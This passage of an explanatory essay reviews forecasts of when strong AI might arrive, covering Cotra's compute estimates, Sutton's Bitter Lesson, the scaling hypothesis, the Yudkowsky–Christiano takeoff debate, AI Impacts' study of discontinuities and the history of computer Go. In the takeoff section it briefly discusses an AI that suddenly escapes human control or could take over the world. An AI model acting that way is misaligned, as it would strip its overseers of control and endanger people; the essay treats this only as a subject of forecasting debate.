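Better algorithms could shorten the wait. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review of how Cotra's forecast has fared, puts recent growth at 3.6-fold a year in compute and threefold a year in how efficiently developers use it. Together, these rates would close the gap in about 14 years. But most of the efficiency gains come from training neural networks and might not reduce the compute needed to imitate evolution. The philanthropist Holden Karnofsky, on his blog Cold Takes, is more cautious about dates and says that a run on evolution's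 scale will probably become affordable this century if Cotra's growth rates hold.

Cotra's figure of 10⁴¹ is very uncertain. Shulman and Bostrom had instead counted neurons, starting from the world's insects, and estimated that a computer would need between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ FLOP per second to repeat evolution in one year, or about 3 × 10³⁸ to 3 × 10⁵¹ FLOP in total. Cotra's figure is near the bottom of this range. Ahuja and Schmidt calculated an upper bound of 2 × 10⁴⁰ from the solar energy that reaches the Earth.

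Critics have argued that Cotra left things out, such as the computation needed to simulate the world in which a population evolves. Ahuja and Schmidt collected estimates of this that run from a negligible amount to 10⁶⁰ FLOP, enough to simulate the whole planet molecule by molecule. Correcting for the selection effect, in case intelligence evolved on Earth by luck, could add up to six orders of magnitude. At fivefold annual growth, though, that would delay the date by only about nine years. The date depends much more on how long the growth lasts than on how much computation evolution used.

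### Why training may need far less

Cotra used the figure for simulating a billion years of evolution as a soft upper limit on the computation needed to build strong AI, on the assumption that methods people design should be at least as efficient as natural selection. There is good reason to think they can be, because much of natural selection went into other things, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites. Intelligence also requires a long childhood and a brain that uses a lot of energy, so cleverer animals didn't always leave more offspring. And evolution keeps producing the same lethal mutations. Shulman and Bostrom thought an engineer could avoid all these inefficiencies, but they couldn't say whether this would reduce the computation by 5 orders of magnitude or 25.

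Gradient-based training, which follows the slope of the loss, saves effort in another way. Suppose a network has a billion weights. Someone who knew nothing about its structure could nudge one weight, run the network again and see how the loss changed. Finding the slope for every weight this way would take a billion extra runs. Backpropagation, the method developers use, applies the chain rule of calculus backwards through the network's layers and finds all billion slopes with roughly as much computation as two extra runs.

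Turing noticed part of the problem when he wrote that the information reaching a pupil taught only by reward and punishment can't exceed the number of rewards and punishments. Natural selection gets even less information from each animal, little more than the number of offspring it left in its lifetime. By contrast, training a language model corrects every weight after each batch of text, and every word in the batch contributes to the correction.

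This doesn't mean training is a billion times more efficient than evolution. A population tests many variants at once, and sexual reproduction combines the successful ones. Evolution also had to find the brain's layout and learning rules, while gradient training mostly adjusts weights in an architecture people have already chosen. Gradient training also needs a loss that changes smoothly as the weights change. Nobody has written down such a loss for general intelligence, so developers train models to predict text and solve checkable problems instead.

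Cotra's other estimates show how much the answer depends on these points. In one, she assumes that a search guided by gradients has to find only about as many numbers as there are bytes in the human genome. Epoch AI's summary of her report gives the median for this estimate as about 10³³ FLOP, a hundred million times less than evolution and about nine years beyond Grok 4 at fivefold annual growth. In another, she counts only the computing that one human brain does between birth and the age of 32, about 10²⁷ FLOP before adjustments, or twice what Grok 4 used. But a newborn's brain is already the product of evolution, so this figure leaves out most of the search, and Cotra gave it little weight. These estimates are too far apart to show when blind methods will succeed, but they make it hard to argue that such methods would need an impossible amount of computing.

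### The Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training machines by reward, drew a similar conclusion from the history of AI. In his essay "The Bitter Lesson" (2019), he argued that general methods that can use more computing power have repeatedly beaten methods built on human knowledge.

In Sutton's examples, researchers put their own understanding of a subject into a program, which helps at first and is satisfying to do. Then progress slows, and someone wins with a simpler method and much more computing. In chess, the program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook programs that contained knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract. Sutton thought that the contents of minds are hopelessly complicated, and that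 researchers should build in only the methods by which a machine can discover such things for itself. He thought two methods, search and learning, could scale without limit.

Rodney Brooks replied within days, in "A Better Lesson". He pointed out that image-recognition networks, one of the main successes of deep learning, have a human insight built into them, which is that a cat is still a cat if it moves to another part of the picture. Their designers used an architecture that treats every part of the picture alike, so the network didn't have to learn this. People also chose the rest of the architecture and prepared the data, so in Brooks's view the human ingenuity had moved to a different part of the work.

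Brooks is right about this, but knowing that objects can move around in a picture is far less than knowing how to recognise a cat. Sutton's history supports the view that builders who know something about learning can manage without a theory of the skill they want, but it gives less support to the idea that they can manage without knowing which skill they want. Chess has a winner, and a transcript of speech is right or wrong, so the researchers in his examples could always tell whether a change had helped. There may be no such test for developing a new scientific explanation, so Deutsch's objection still has some force there.

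Sutton has since said that large language models are a doubtful example of his lesson, because they get so much of their knowledge from human writing. He expects machines that learn from their own experience to overtake them.

### The scaling hypothesis

The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen made the case for language models in "The Scaling Hypothesis" (2020), shortly after OpenAI announced GPT-3. GPT-3 had much the same design as GPT-2 but over a hundred times as many parameters, 175 billion. It could pick up many new tasks from a few examples in its prompt, which GPT-2 could barely do. The strong form of the hypothesis is that people can reach general intelligence by finding an architecture that keeps improving with size, then training ever larger versions of it on ever more varied data. On this view, sophisticated behaviour appears because it is the easiest way to lower the loss.

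The argument for this starts from what a model has to learn to predict text. It can first lower its loss a great deal by learning which letters and words are common, and then by learning grammar. As it exhausts these patterns, its remaining errors are increasingly about meaning. To predict the next move in the record of a game between two chess masters, for example, a model needs something that works like knowledge of chess. Improvements that involve facts and reasoning change the average loss only slightly, so a small fall in the loss late in training might reflect a large gain in ability.

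Measurements made the hypothesis more than a guess. Jared Kaplan and colleagues had reported in "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) that the loss falls smoothly as compute C rises, roughly as

L ∝ C^(−0.05)

so that ten times the compute multiplies the loss by about 0.89. Six years later, Astral Codex Ten judges that such laws have mostly held. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had objected to Cotra's forecast partly because he expected a new paradigm to make her calculations irrelevant, and none has appeared so far. The closest thing was the practice of letting models calculate for longer before they answer, which spread around 2024.

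The best reply is that the law predicts only the loss. Nobody has a formula for working out from a model's loss whether it could run a laboratory, and researchers still dispute how suddenly particular abilities appear. A model that predicted human text perfectly could also perfectly imitate the people who wrote it, but it isn't obvious that it would be any better than they are at discovering things none of them knew. Developers now address this partly by rewarding models for solving problems, which wasn't part of the original method.

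Progress has come from better algorithms as well as scale. By Astral Codex Ten's figures, effective compute has grown 10.7-fold a year, and a threefold annual gain in algorithmic efficiency makes up nearly half of that growth on a logarithmic scale. Cotra had allowed for a gain of only about 30% a year, which is the main reason her forecast, centred on the 2050s, now looks too late. Many of the people who found the better algorithms did so by trying variations and keeping what lowered the loss, with little theory of why it worked. Their knowledge is closer to Goodyear's knowledge of rubber than to the explanation of intelligence that Deutsch has in mind.

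### Algorithms that design AI

Jeff Clune, a computer scientist who has worked at Uber and OpenAI, would leave more of the design to search. In a 2019 paper on what he calls AI-generating algorithms, he described the usual approach as a manual path, in which researchers look for the building blocks of intelligence without knowing what they are or how many they need, and will later have to fit them together. Because learned solutions have so often replaced hand-designed ones, he argued, people should let algorithms search for the architecture and the learning method, and also generate the training problems.

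Generating the problems is the least familiar part. Clune and colleagues tried it with POET, a program that trains simple two-legged figures to cross obstacle courses in a simulated world. POET makes altered copies of the courses, discards any that are too easy or too hard for the current walkers, and trains walkers on the rest. It periodically tries each walker on the other courses, in case a skill learned on one is useful on another. POET produced walkers that could cross very difficult courses after learning on easier ones, in a sequence nobody had planned. The researchers found that training directly on the difficult courses usually failed.

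More recently, Clune and others applied the idea to software. Their Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) keeps a collection of coding programs that edit their own code, tests each new version on programming tasks and builds on the promising ones. Its score on a standard coding test rose from 20% to 50%. The underlying language model stayed the same, so the search improved only the tools and procedures around it.

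In both cases people defined the search space. POET could generate new arrangements of stumps, gaps and rough ground, but not a social life or a language, because its simulated world could not represent them. Natural evolution has kept producing new kinds of problem for billions of years, and nobody has yet built a program that does so for long. Such a program might also need computing on the scale of Cotra's 10⁴¹ FLOP, although a search that started from a trained language model would have a long head start over one that started from a worm.

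If Clune's approach worked, its builders would understand the result even less than developers understand today's language models, because they would have chosen neither the architecture nor the training problems. But they would still have set out to produce general intelligence.

### The network that wakes up

In Arthur C. Clarke's 1960s story "Dial F for Frankenstein", engineers accidentally create a machine mind when they link the world's telephone exchanges by satellite. Soon afterwards, every telephone rings at once. The exchanges have become the neurons of a huge brain, which begins to play with the systems it controls, as a baby might. In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge included a milder version among the ways superhuman intelligence might arise, suggesting that large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up".

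A writer in Scientific American imagined intelligence emerging under the right conditions, and thought the internet, which then had about 15 billion active connections, might already be providing them. He argued that it was more promising than a box of spare parts because it contained many algorithms for finding structure in data, and its parts constantly responded to one another and to people. He didn't claim to know whether a strong AI could emerge from it.

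The number of connections in a network is a poor reason to expect strong AI. A large language model has as many connections before training as after, but before training its weights are random and its output is gibberish. Training then makes billions of adjustments to the weights, each based on how well the whole network has just performed. Evolution did something comparable with brains, since animals whose brains worked badly were less likely to have descendants.

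Nothing adjusts the internet in this way. For the network as a whole to become intelligent, some score would have to depend on how intelligently the whole network behaved, and changes that raised the score would have to persist. Routing software adjusts itself to deliver data quickly, and advertising systems adjust themselves to get clicks, but no signal rewards the combination for reasoning or planning. Natural selection can't act on the whole network either, because there is only one internet and it has no offspring. Engineers also make such a change less likely, because they treat unexpected behaviour as a fault and remove it.

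Selection could in principle act on programs inside the network. A computer virus that copies itself with small errors could evolve, with the versions that spread best becoming more common. But a random change to ordinary software nearly always breaks it, and such selection favours spreading and avoiding removal, which bacteria manage without intelligence. Cotra estimates that selection of that kind took about 10⁴¹ FLOP of nervous activity to produce a human mind, whereas Clarke's fictional telephone exchanges develop a mind overnight.

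Vinge's version is more plausible because it includes the users. People already reason and plan, and millions of them working together over a network can solve problems that none of them could solve alone. Whether that counts as a single intelligence is debatable, but the intelligence would come mostly from the people, and it wouldn't be a strong AI.

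## Two views on whether its arrival could be foreseen

In their debate about how AI would develop, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano (2021) both assumed that people would build strong AI on purpose. Yudkowsky, who expects the result to be disastrous, wrote that building it deliberately is easier than building it by accident. Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, expected people to see it coming and to invest heavily. They disagreed about how much warning the world would get. Yudkowsky thinks strong AI could look decades away, even to experts, until shortly before somebody builds it. Christiano thinks technology usually progresses regularly enough for people to track it.

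### Rutherford and Szilard

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, illustrates the first view with a story from nuclear physics. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who hoped to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read a newspaper report of the speech the next day, and it irritated him. While out walking, he thought of a way to do it. Suppose that an atom of some element gives off two neutrons whenever one neutron hits it. Those two can hit two more atoms, and so on. If each neutron leads on average to k new ones, then after n rounds one neutron has become

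kⁿ

With k = 2, the number of neutrons doubles each round and reaches about 10²⁴ after eighty rounds, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. Szilard described the walk many years later, so the actual timing may have been less neat than it is in the story.

Rutherford had good reasons for his opinion. Experimenters at the time split atoms by firing charged particles at them, and nearly all the particles missed, so the experiments used far more energy than they released. He was right about the only method he knew, but he extended his conclusion to every possible method. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, accused some of his colleagues of the same error. A major report on the future of AI had described superhuman robots as probably impossible, without giving any argument, and Russell called this "betting against human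 ingenuity".

However, Szilard had only an idea in 1933. He didn't know which element would work, and he spent years on the wrong ones. By December 1938 he had nearly given up. That month Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, two chemists in Berlin, found that neutrons break uranium into much lighter elements, which Szilard had not predicted. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago started the first chain reaction in December 1942, using a pile of hundreds of tonnes of graphite and about fifty tonnes of uranium and uranium oxide, and it produced half a watt. The bomb took more than two further years and a programme that employed over 100,000 people.

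The idea came without warning, but the reactor took nine years, another discovery and a large industrial effort. Once physicists knew about fission, those who followed the subject had almost four years' notice of a reactor, but they still couldn't predict when developments would come. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, points out that Szilard helped to warn the American government in 1939 but could not have told it that a bomb would be ready to test in six years. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book the website accompanies, don't claim to know when strong AI will arrive either.

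The nine years may be a poor guide to AI, though. Nobody in 1933 had a stock of purified uranium or a factory for making more. AI laboratories already have the chips, data and engineers, and could probably test a new idea about training within weeks. If strong AI needs only one more idea, the gap between idea and machine could be much shorter than Szilard's. But having the chips ready won't help much if strong AI also needs something comparable to the discovery of fission.

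### The fire-alarm essay

*There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students answer a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, compared with only 10% for those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke. Five of the eight groups of three real students did nothing, even when the smoke was thick enough to make them cough. Each student was apparently trying to look calm while checking whether the others were worried.

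Yudkowsky concluded that a fire alarm is useful mainly because it lets everyone know that everyone else has heard it, so nobody will look foolish for leaving. He argued that strong AI would have no such alarm, because people could dispute any sign of it, including AlphaGo's victory, which they could attribute to Go being easier than they had thought.

Yudkowsky supported this with history. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Fermi was 90% confident that nobody could sustain a chain reaction in uranium, and three years later he did it himself. Yudkowsky argued that if these men couldn't foresee their own success, people further from the work have even less chance of doing so. A technology arrives when the best-informed team is ready, but everyone else judges how far off it is by what they themselves know. They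 also judge its difficulty by present tools. He guessed that one graduate student could do in a week almost anything that the whole field of neural networks could barely do five years before.

He had also asked a panel of well-known AI researchers, most of whom agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident nobody could do within two years. After a silence, two answered. One said that no robot would put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking any. The other chose Winograd schemas, sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", in which a program has to work out what "it" refers to. Programs were getting 50 or 60% of these right, and the researcher predicted that they would not reach 80 or 90%.

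Within months a program reached about 70%, and Yudkowsky suspected that the researcher was getting nervous. But programs didn't reach about 90% until 2019, after the two years were up, so the prediction was narrowly correct. Apparently an expert who thinks carefully about a specific task can make useful predictions about the next two years, but that doesn't mean the expert can usefully predict AGI thirty years ahead.

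A survey from the same period gives Yudkowsky better support. Katja Grace and colleagues asked several hundred machine-learning researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the combined answer put a 50% chance at 44 years. When they asked other researchers the same question about every occupation, the combined answer was 121 years. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay suggested that the second group had first dated several particular occupations and then felt obliged to put the last one much later. Even so, the researchers can't have had a firm view if the wording of the question could move their answer by 77 years.

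### How much the cases prove

The historical cases are weaker evidence than they seem. Wilbur Wright made his prediction privately to his brother, when he was discouraged by a season of disappointing gliders. Accounts of what he said also differ, since *If Anyone Builds It* gives the figure as a thousand years. Fermi's 90% confidence that a thing was impossible still left it a one in ten chance, and things that likely happen fairly often. He changed his mind once experiments showed that uranium gives off spare neutrons. The examples are also famous because the forecasts failed. Yudkowsky accepts that people also said flight was fifty years away when it was, but argues that being fifty years away and being two years away can feel the same.

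That can be true even of a perfect forecaster. Another reader of the essay imagined rolling a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1. The chance on each roll is p = 1/20, so the expected number of rolls still to come is

1 / p = 20

It is still 20 just before the roll that shows a 1, and there is no mistake in this. If each roll were a year, the right forecast would be "twenty years, on average" right up to the end. But the same forecaster would also have to say that the chance of success in the next two years was

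1 − (19/20)² ≈ 10%

and could never be confident that nothing would happen soon. Wright and Fermi's examples are therefore a good reason to be unsure about dates. They aren't a reason to think that an expert who says fifty years is probably about to be surprised.

Research is unlike rolling a die if its results accumulate, because someone who needs ten parts and has found eight should expect a shorter wait than someone who has found two. According to *If Anyone Builds It*, the community forecast on the website Metaculus for the first "truly general AI" was 2049 in 2021, 2037 a year later and 2033 a year after that. The expected wait fell from 28 years to 15 and then to 10. If the forecasters had thought research was like rolling a die, it would have stayed at 28. They evidently thought they were learning how much work was left. If their later estimate was right, they had badly misjudged this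 in 2021, so the same figures also support Yudkowsky's claim that people are bad at such estimates.

Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, replied to the essay in "Beyond fire alarms" (2021). She doubted that fear of embarrassment explains as much as Yudkowsky thought, either in a smoky room or in the debate about AI. She also argued that people often act on an uncertain danger gradually, without an unmistakable signal, so the absence of a fire alarm matters less than Yudkowsky suggested.

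Later events fit her reply quite well. Yudkowsky expected a machine's conversation to impress researchers only once the machine was already an AGI. ChatGPT impressed many people in 2022, and it soon became respectable to say that AGI might be a few years away. But he was right that no sign would settle how close AGI is, because informed people still disagree about it. Strong AI could surprise much of the field even if some people had predicted its date correctly, since nobody would know beforehand whom to believe.

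### Christiano's case for regular progress

In reporting their survey, Grace and colleagues (2017) gave a reason for optimism about forecasting. They wrote that individual breakthroughs are unpredictable, but long-term progress in fields such as computer hardware, genomics and solar energy has been impressively regular. Both can be true because many small surprises can add up to a steady average, much as an insurer can predict next year's claims without knowing who will crash.

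People were already debating in 2008 whether AI would develop this way. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes how the economist Robin Hanson expected a gradual change like the Industrial Revolution, with each invention helping people make the next.

Christiano argues that a slightly worse machine comes before a very good one. If the very good machine would transform the economy, the slightly worse one should already be extremely valuable, so somebody will have built and sold it. If someone can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, half that amount should have been enough to train a very profitable one six months earlier.

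In a second conversation, Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky compared AI with older technologies. Christiano distinguished an innovation, such as a prototype built by a few people, from an industry, in which thousands compete to improve something customers already want. Prototypes can jump ahead of everything before them, mostly because hardly anyone had been trying. But they usually have little effect on the world until many people have improved them, by which time progress is steadier. The Wright brothers' aeroplane, for example, had to get much better before it mattered. Christiano thought deep learning was already an industry, in which new ideas increasingly helped about as much as making the model somewhat larger. He expected AI to resemble computers, cars, trains and solar panels, and said Yudkowsky expected it to resemble nuclear weapons.

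Nuclear weapons were the hardest case for him, and he treated them as the outer limit of what was plausible. The Manhattan Project took years and cost tens of billions of today's dollars. He estimated that the United States, which paid for it, already accounted for about a third of the world's spending on munitions. He thought it took a few more years and a few tens of billions more for the bomb to become a really significant improvement in destruction per dollar.

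Yudkowsky accepted that there are always precursors, but said they need not be useful. Fermi's pile was close to sustaining a chain reaction an hour before it did so. The Wright brothers had earlier machines, but none that flew 80% slower. Chimpanzees have nearly all the machinery of a human brain, but have not made anything close to a tenth of the progress humans made toward reaching the moon. He suspected that people who like smooth graphs look for industries that have them. World output grows smoothly, he said, because many separate things contribute to it and limit one another.

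Christiano answered the chimpanzee example by arguing that evolution was selecting for offspring and produced scientists as a side effect. A feature that nobody is trying to improve can change very quickly when something else changes. AI developers are trying to make their systems useful, so usefulness should improve more steadily for them than it did for evolution. Yudkowsky replied that this explains why AI might be different but doesn't show that it will be. He added that human evolution at least proves that a fairly small change to a brain can produce a huge gain in ability.

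The chain reaction was his clearest example. If k is slightly below 1, the neutrons die out, and if it is slightly above 1, they multiply. After 10,000 rounds,

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00005, while 1.001¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 22,000

A 0.2% change in k makes the difference between almost nothing and an explosion of neutrons. Yudkowsky thinks an AI's ability to improve itself could cross a similar threshold. Each improvement would lead to less than one further improvement before the threshold and more than one after it.

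But the Chicago pile didn't surprise its builders. Fermi's team had been raising k in a series of trial piles, and as they stacked the last one they counted neutrons after each layer. Fermi correctly calculated in advance which layer would take the pile past the threshold. Although the output jumped, k rose gradually, and the physicists knew to measure k. Most of the world had no idea the pile was coming, because the project was secret.

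Christiano proposed a quantity like k for AI: the time a system would take to improve itself enormously without human help. He guessed that this time was halving roughly every year. Yudkowsky doubted that such a time existed for systems such as GPT-3, which he thought would never improve themselves that much however long they ran. Neither had measurements. If such a quantity exists and researchers learn to measure it, a laboratory could foresee even a very abrupt jump; otherwise, it might not learn of the threshold until it had crossed it.

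### Looking for jumps in the record

For AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group expanded until 2020, researchers searched historical measurements for jumps and calculated the size of each in years of earlier progress:

size of jump = (new value − last value) / yearly rate − years elapsed

In their own example, a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new machine takes it to 800. That is 200 units, or 100 years of progress, in five years:

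(800 − 600) / 2 − 5 = 95 years

The group counted jumps of more than ten years and called those of a hundred years or more large. It also judged whether the earlier trend was clear enough to show that the new value really departed from it.

It examined 38 trends, and 20 of them contained at least one jump to ten or more years ahead of trend. Ten events produced a jump that was both large and clear in at least one measure. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, put the speed of messages across the ocean about 2,000 years ahead of trend, because they had previously gone by ship. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead in energy released per unit of weight. But the weak evidence available doesn't clearly show an advance in energy per dollar, which agrees with what Christiano said about them.

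These proportions don't apply to technology in general, because AI Impacts picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps. "20 out of 38" is therefore something like an upper limit on how common jumps are in similar trends. Even among these trends, only about 1.4% of new data points were large, clear jumps. Neither figure is the probability that strong AI will arrive with a jump. But the study shows that jumps of more than a century happen, so nobody can rule one out on principle.

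The results also depend on how the researchers drew the trend. When they assumed linear or exponential growth in the tonnage of Royal Navy ships, they found eleven jumps, each equal to ten to a hundred years of progress. They found none with a hyperbolic curve, which gets steeper faster than an exponential. If researchers choose the curve after seeing the data, many jumps may no longer count as surprises.

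How often large jumps occur also depends on what people measure. Of 16 trends in features of products, such as the size of ships or the height of buildings, 11 had a large jump, compared with none of the six trends that came closer to measuring what the product was for, such as the amount of cotton a person could clean in a day. Six is a small number, but the difference is what Christiano would predict. People compete hard to make products better at what they are for, but they have less reason to build the tallest possible tower every year.

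AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* used ratings from a Swedish association that plays chess programs against one another on standard hardware. Between 1984 and 2018, the best program's Elo rating rose in roughly a straight line, with no sudden jump equal to ten years of progress at the usual rate. The largest jump, in 2008, equaled four years of progress, partly because the association moved programs to faster computers. This is good evidence that chess software improved steadily, but weaker evidence about Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, because IBM built special hardware for it.

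AlexNet is a much weaker case. This neural network won a contest for labelling photographs in 2012 and persuaded many researchers to take up deep learning. AI Impacts found no jump of ten years, but it had only two years of earlier results to compare. The best error rates were about 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011, an improvement of 2.4 percentage points a year. For AlexNet to be ten years early a year later, it would have had to improve by

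11 × 2.4 = 26.4 percentage points

and so make fewer than zero errors. AI Impacts also tried the logarithm and the inverse of the error rate, which avoid this problem, but two earlier results are still too few to establish a trend. AlexNet's error rate of about 16% startled people who knew the field, and the absence of a ten-year jump doesn't mean that they should have expected it.

The method also leaves out the first appearance of something new. The group's series for aeroplane speed starts in 1903 and has only one jump in the next seventy years, in 1956, equal to 19 years of progress at the earlier rate. The series can't show whether people should have expected the Wright brothers' first flight, because there was no earlier trend to extrapolate. Yudkowsky's examples are about first appearances like this one. AI Impacts replies that an important invention should also show up as a jump in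 some broader measure that people were already improving, and that such jumps are rare. The group found none of the arguments for a jump near AGI convincing, but it considers the question open.

### What each view predicts

Christiano made his view precise enough to fail. He predicted that world output would double within some period of four years before it first doubled within a single year. A four-year doubling needs growth of

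2^(1/4) − 1 ≈ 19% a year

compared with about 3% in recent decades. Yudkowsky expected ordinary growth to continue until an AI suddenly escaped human control. If growth rose to 10% and then 20% as AI spread through the economy, he would be wrong about this. If strong AI appeared while growth was still about 3%, and output then doubled within a year without a slower doubling first, Christiano would be wrong. Neither has happened.

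Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about the systems that come before strong AI. In 2021 Yudkowsky thought GPT-3 had very few uses because it was not quite right and not quite complete, and compared it to a car that can handle 99% of situations on the road. Its successors are still incomplete, yet a great many people and companies pay for them. That favours Christiano, whose view requires weaker systems to be valuable. It isn't decisive, because Yudkowsky claimed only that the precursors needn't change the world much before strong AI did, not that they would be worthless.

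Yudkowsky's view is harder to test because it fits so many outcomes. Ajeya Cotra asked him how long the final stretch of self-improvement might take, and understood him to think that anything from two hours to two years was possible. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky had no short-term predictions in which AI would look different from other technologies. Yudkowsky could reasonably answer that someone who thinks a date is unpredictable shouldn't be expected to predict it. Still, because his view fits both a slow approach and a sudden one, seeing either would be little evidence for it.

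Even if Christiano is right about regular progress, people might not be able to predict when strong AI will arrive. Anyone with the Swedish ratings could estimate when chess programs would catch up with the world champion, because the champion had a rating too. Nobody knows what value on any chart corresponds to strong AI, so a forecaster could predict the whole trend correctly and still get the date wrong by years.

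## What was predicted about computer Go before 2016

Go players are rated on a scale of playing strength, so people could forecast when programs would reach the top of it. Several did before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016. Their predictions are the best evidence on whether informed people foresaw that win, but newspapers have quoted some of them far more often than others.

### Why chess methods failed

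In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the 361 intersections of a 19 by 19 grid. A player captures stones by surrounding them, and wins by controlling more of the board than the opponent.

A chess program works through its possible moves, the opponent's replies, its own replies to those, and so on, which produces a branching tree. If every position offers b moves, looking d moves ahead means considering about

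bᵈ

positions. A chess player has 35 to 40 moves to choose from on average, and a Go player about 250. Four moves ahead, that makes 35⁴ ≈ 1.5 million positions in chess and 250⁴ ≈ 3.9 billion in Go. Twelve moves ahead, the depth to which Deep Blue usually searched, the tree for Go is about 18 billion times as large. Programs can safely skip many branches, but most Go programmers thought that this would never be enough.

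A bigger problem was how to score the positions at the ends of the branches. A chess program can add up the values of the pieces, with a pawn worth one point and a queen nine, and adjust for their positions. Go stones are all alike, and their value depends on whether the opponent can eventually capture them. Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of the engineers who built Deep Blue, estimated in IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* (2007) that a program might have to search between a thousand and a million positions to determine whether a single group of stones could be captured. A board often has more than ten such groups, and the capture or survival of one can affect its neighbours.

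Programmers therefore tried to give their programs some of what good players know. David Fotland's program The Many Faces of Go could recognise about 1,100 patterns of stones, which it used to narrow some 200 possible moves down to five or ten. Fotland called brute-force search "completely and utterly worthless for Go" in *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game*, a 1997 New York Times article. The article also said that a computer's victory over a Go champion would be a sign that AI was becoming as good as human intelligence. Anyone who believed this was in effect forecasting strong AI when they forecast such a victory, and would naturally pick a distant date.

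### Ranks and handicaps

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) describes how human players are ranked. Beginners start at about 30 kyu, and the number falls to 1 as they improve. The next rank is 1 dan, and amateur ranks then rise to about 7 dan. Professionals have separate dan ranks, from 1 to 9, which are closer together in strength.

In Go, the weaker player can start with extra stones on the board. One stone makes up for roughly one amateur rank, so a 4 dan would give a 1 dan three stones. Nine stones is a very large handicap. In *Re: computer Go*, a message to a cluster computing mailing list, Peter St. John (2008) compared it to a chess opponent starting without a queen. The handicap a program needs against professionals is a convenient measure of how much weaker it is than they are.

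In the 1990s, Go programs were still far weaker than professionals. From 1987 the Ing Foundation of Taiwan offered prizes to programs that could beat trainee professionals, with more than a million dollars for a win without a handicap. According to computer-go.info, programs only won the prizes for handicaps of 11 stones or more. The same website puts the best programs of 1997 at about 1 kyu, which is hard to believe given its report that in 2003 a leading program, Go++, needed a nine-stone handicap to beat a 5-kyu amateur. That result would make Go++ about 14 kyu.

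### Monte Carlo tree search

The method that changed this was Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which the French programmer Rémi Coulom introduced in 2006 with his program Crazy Stone. It avoids the problem of scoring a position by finishing the game at random, many times over, and counting the wins. Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014), who worked on game-playing programs at the University of Alberta and elsewhere, divide it into four steps, which the program repeats until it runs out of time:

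1. Starting from the current position, follow the most promising moves through the tree to a position at its edge.
2. From there, play random legal moves for both sides until the game ends.
3. Add the win or loss to the record of every position on the path through the tree, and discard the random moves.
4. Add one new position to the tree.

The difficult part is deciding which moves are promising, because a move that has done badly may just have been unlucky. In 2006 Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published a rule for this. If a move has won w of its n simulations, and the program has run N simulations from that position altogether, the program picks the move with the highest value of

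w/n + c × √(ln N / n)

The first term favours moves that have done well, and the second favours moves that the program has hardly tried. The programmer sets c, which is 1 in the following example. Suppose that after 20 simulations, move A has won 7 out of 10, move B has won 4 out of 8 and move C has won 1 out of 2. Their values are

A: 0.70 + 0.55 = 1.25

B: 0.50 + 0.61 = 1.11

C: 0.50 + 1.22 = 1.72

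so the program tries C next, although A has the best record. If C loses that simulation, it still has the highest value and the program tries it again. If it loses again, its record is 1 out of 4 and its value drops to 1.13, while A's is now 1.26. The program goes back to A.

Random games only have to give a rough first estimate of a move's value, which the search tree corrects as it grows. Suppose a move leaves the opponent ten replies, nine of them terrible and one that wins. Against random replies, the move succeeds about 90% of the time and looks excellent. But the program chooses the opponent's replies by the same rule it uses for its own moves, counting the opponent's wins instead. Once the winning reply is in the tree, more and more simulations go through it, and the move's success rate falls towards zero.

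When time runs out, the program usually plays the move with the most wins, even if another has a higher win rate. A move that has won 7 out of 10 games has a 70% win rate, but the margin of error is about 14 percentage points, so a move that has won 65,000 out of 100,000 is a much safer choice.

A basic version of this program needs only the rules of Go. Programmers soon found that it helped to add a little more knowledge, such as a tendency to rescue stones the opponent is about to capture, or a small library of three-by-three patterns. Even so, Schaeffer and colleagues called the approach "intelligence-free artificial intelligence".

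### How far it took the programs

Before 2006, faster processors had hardly helped Go programs. With Monte Carlo tree search, Go programs began to improve with better hardware, as chess programs had, because a faster computer could run more simulations.

In August 2008 a French program, MoGo, beat the 8-dan professional Myungwan Kim with a nine-stone handicap. It ran on a borrowed supercomputer with 800 processors. Kim won their two other games and estimated that MoGo played like a 2 or 3 dan, according to The Technium (2008), a technology blog. A year later the Alberta group's program Fuego beat Chou Chun-hsun, one of the world's best players, with no handicap, though on a small 9-by-9 board.

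Zen, a Japanese program, rose about one rank a year on the Go server KGS, from 1 dan in 2009 to 5 dan at the start of 2012. That March it beat Masaki Takemiya, a 9-dan professional, with a four-stone handicap. Crazy Stone beat other 9-dan professionals in 2013 and 2014, also with four stones. The handicap programs needed to beat professionals had fallen from nine stones to four in under four years, then stayed at four for the next two.

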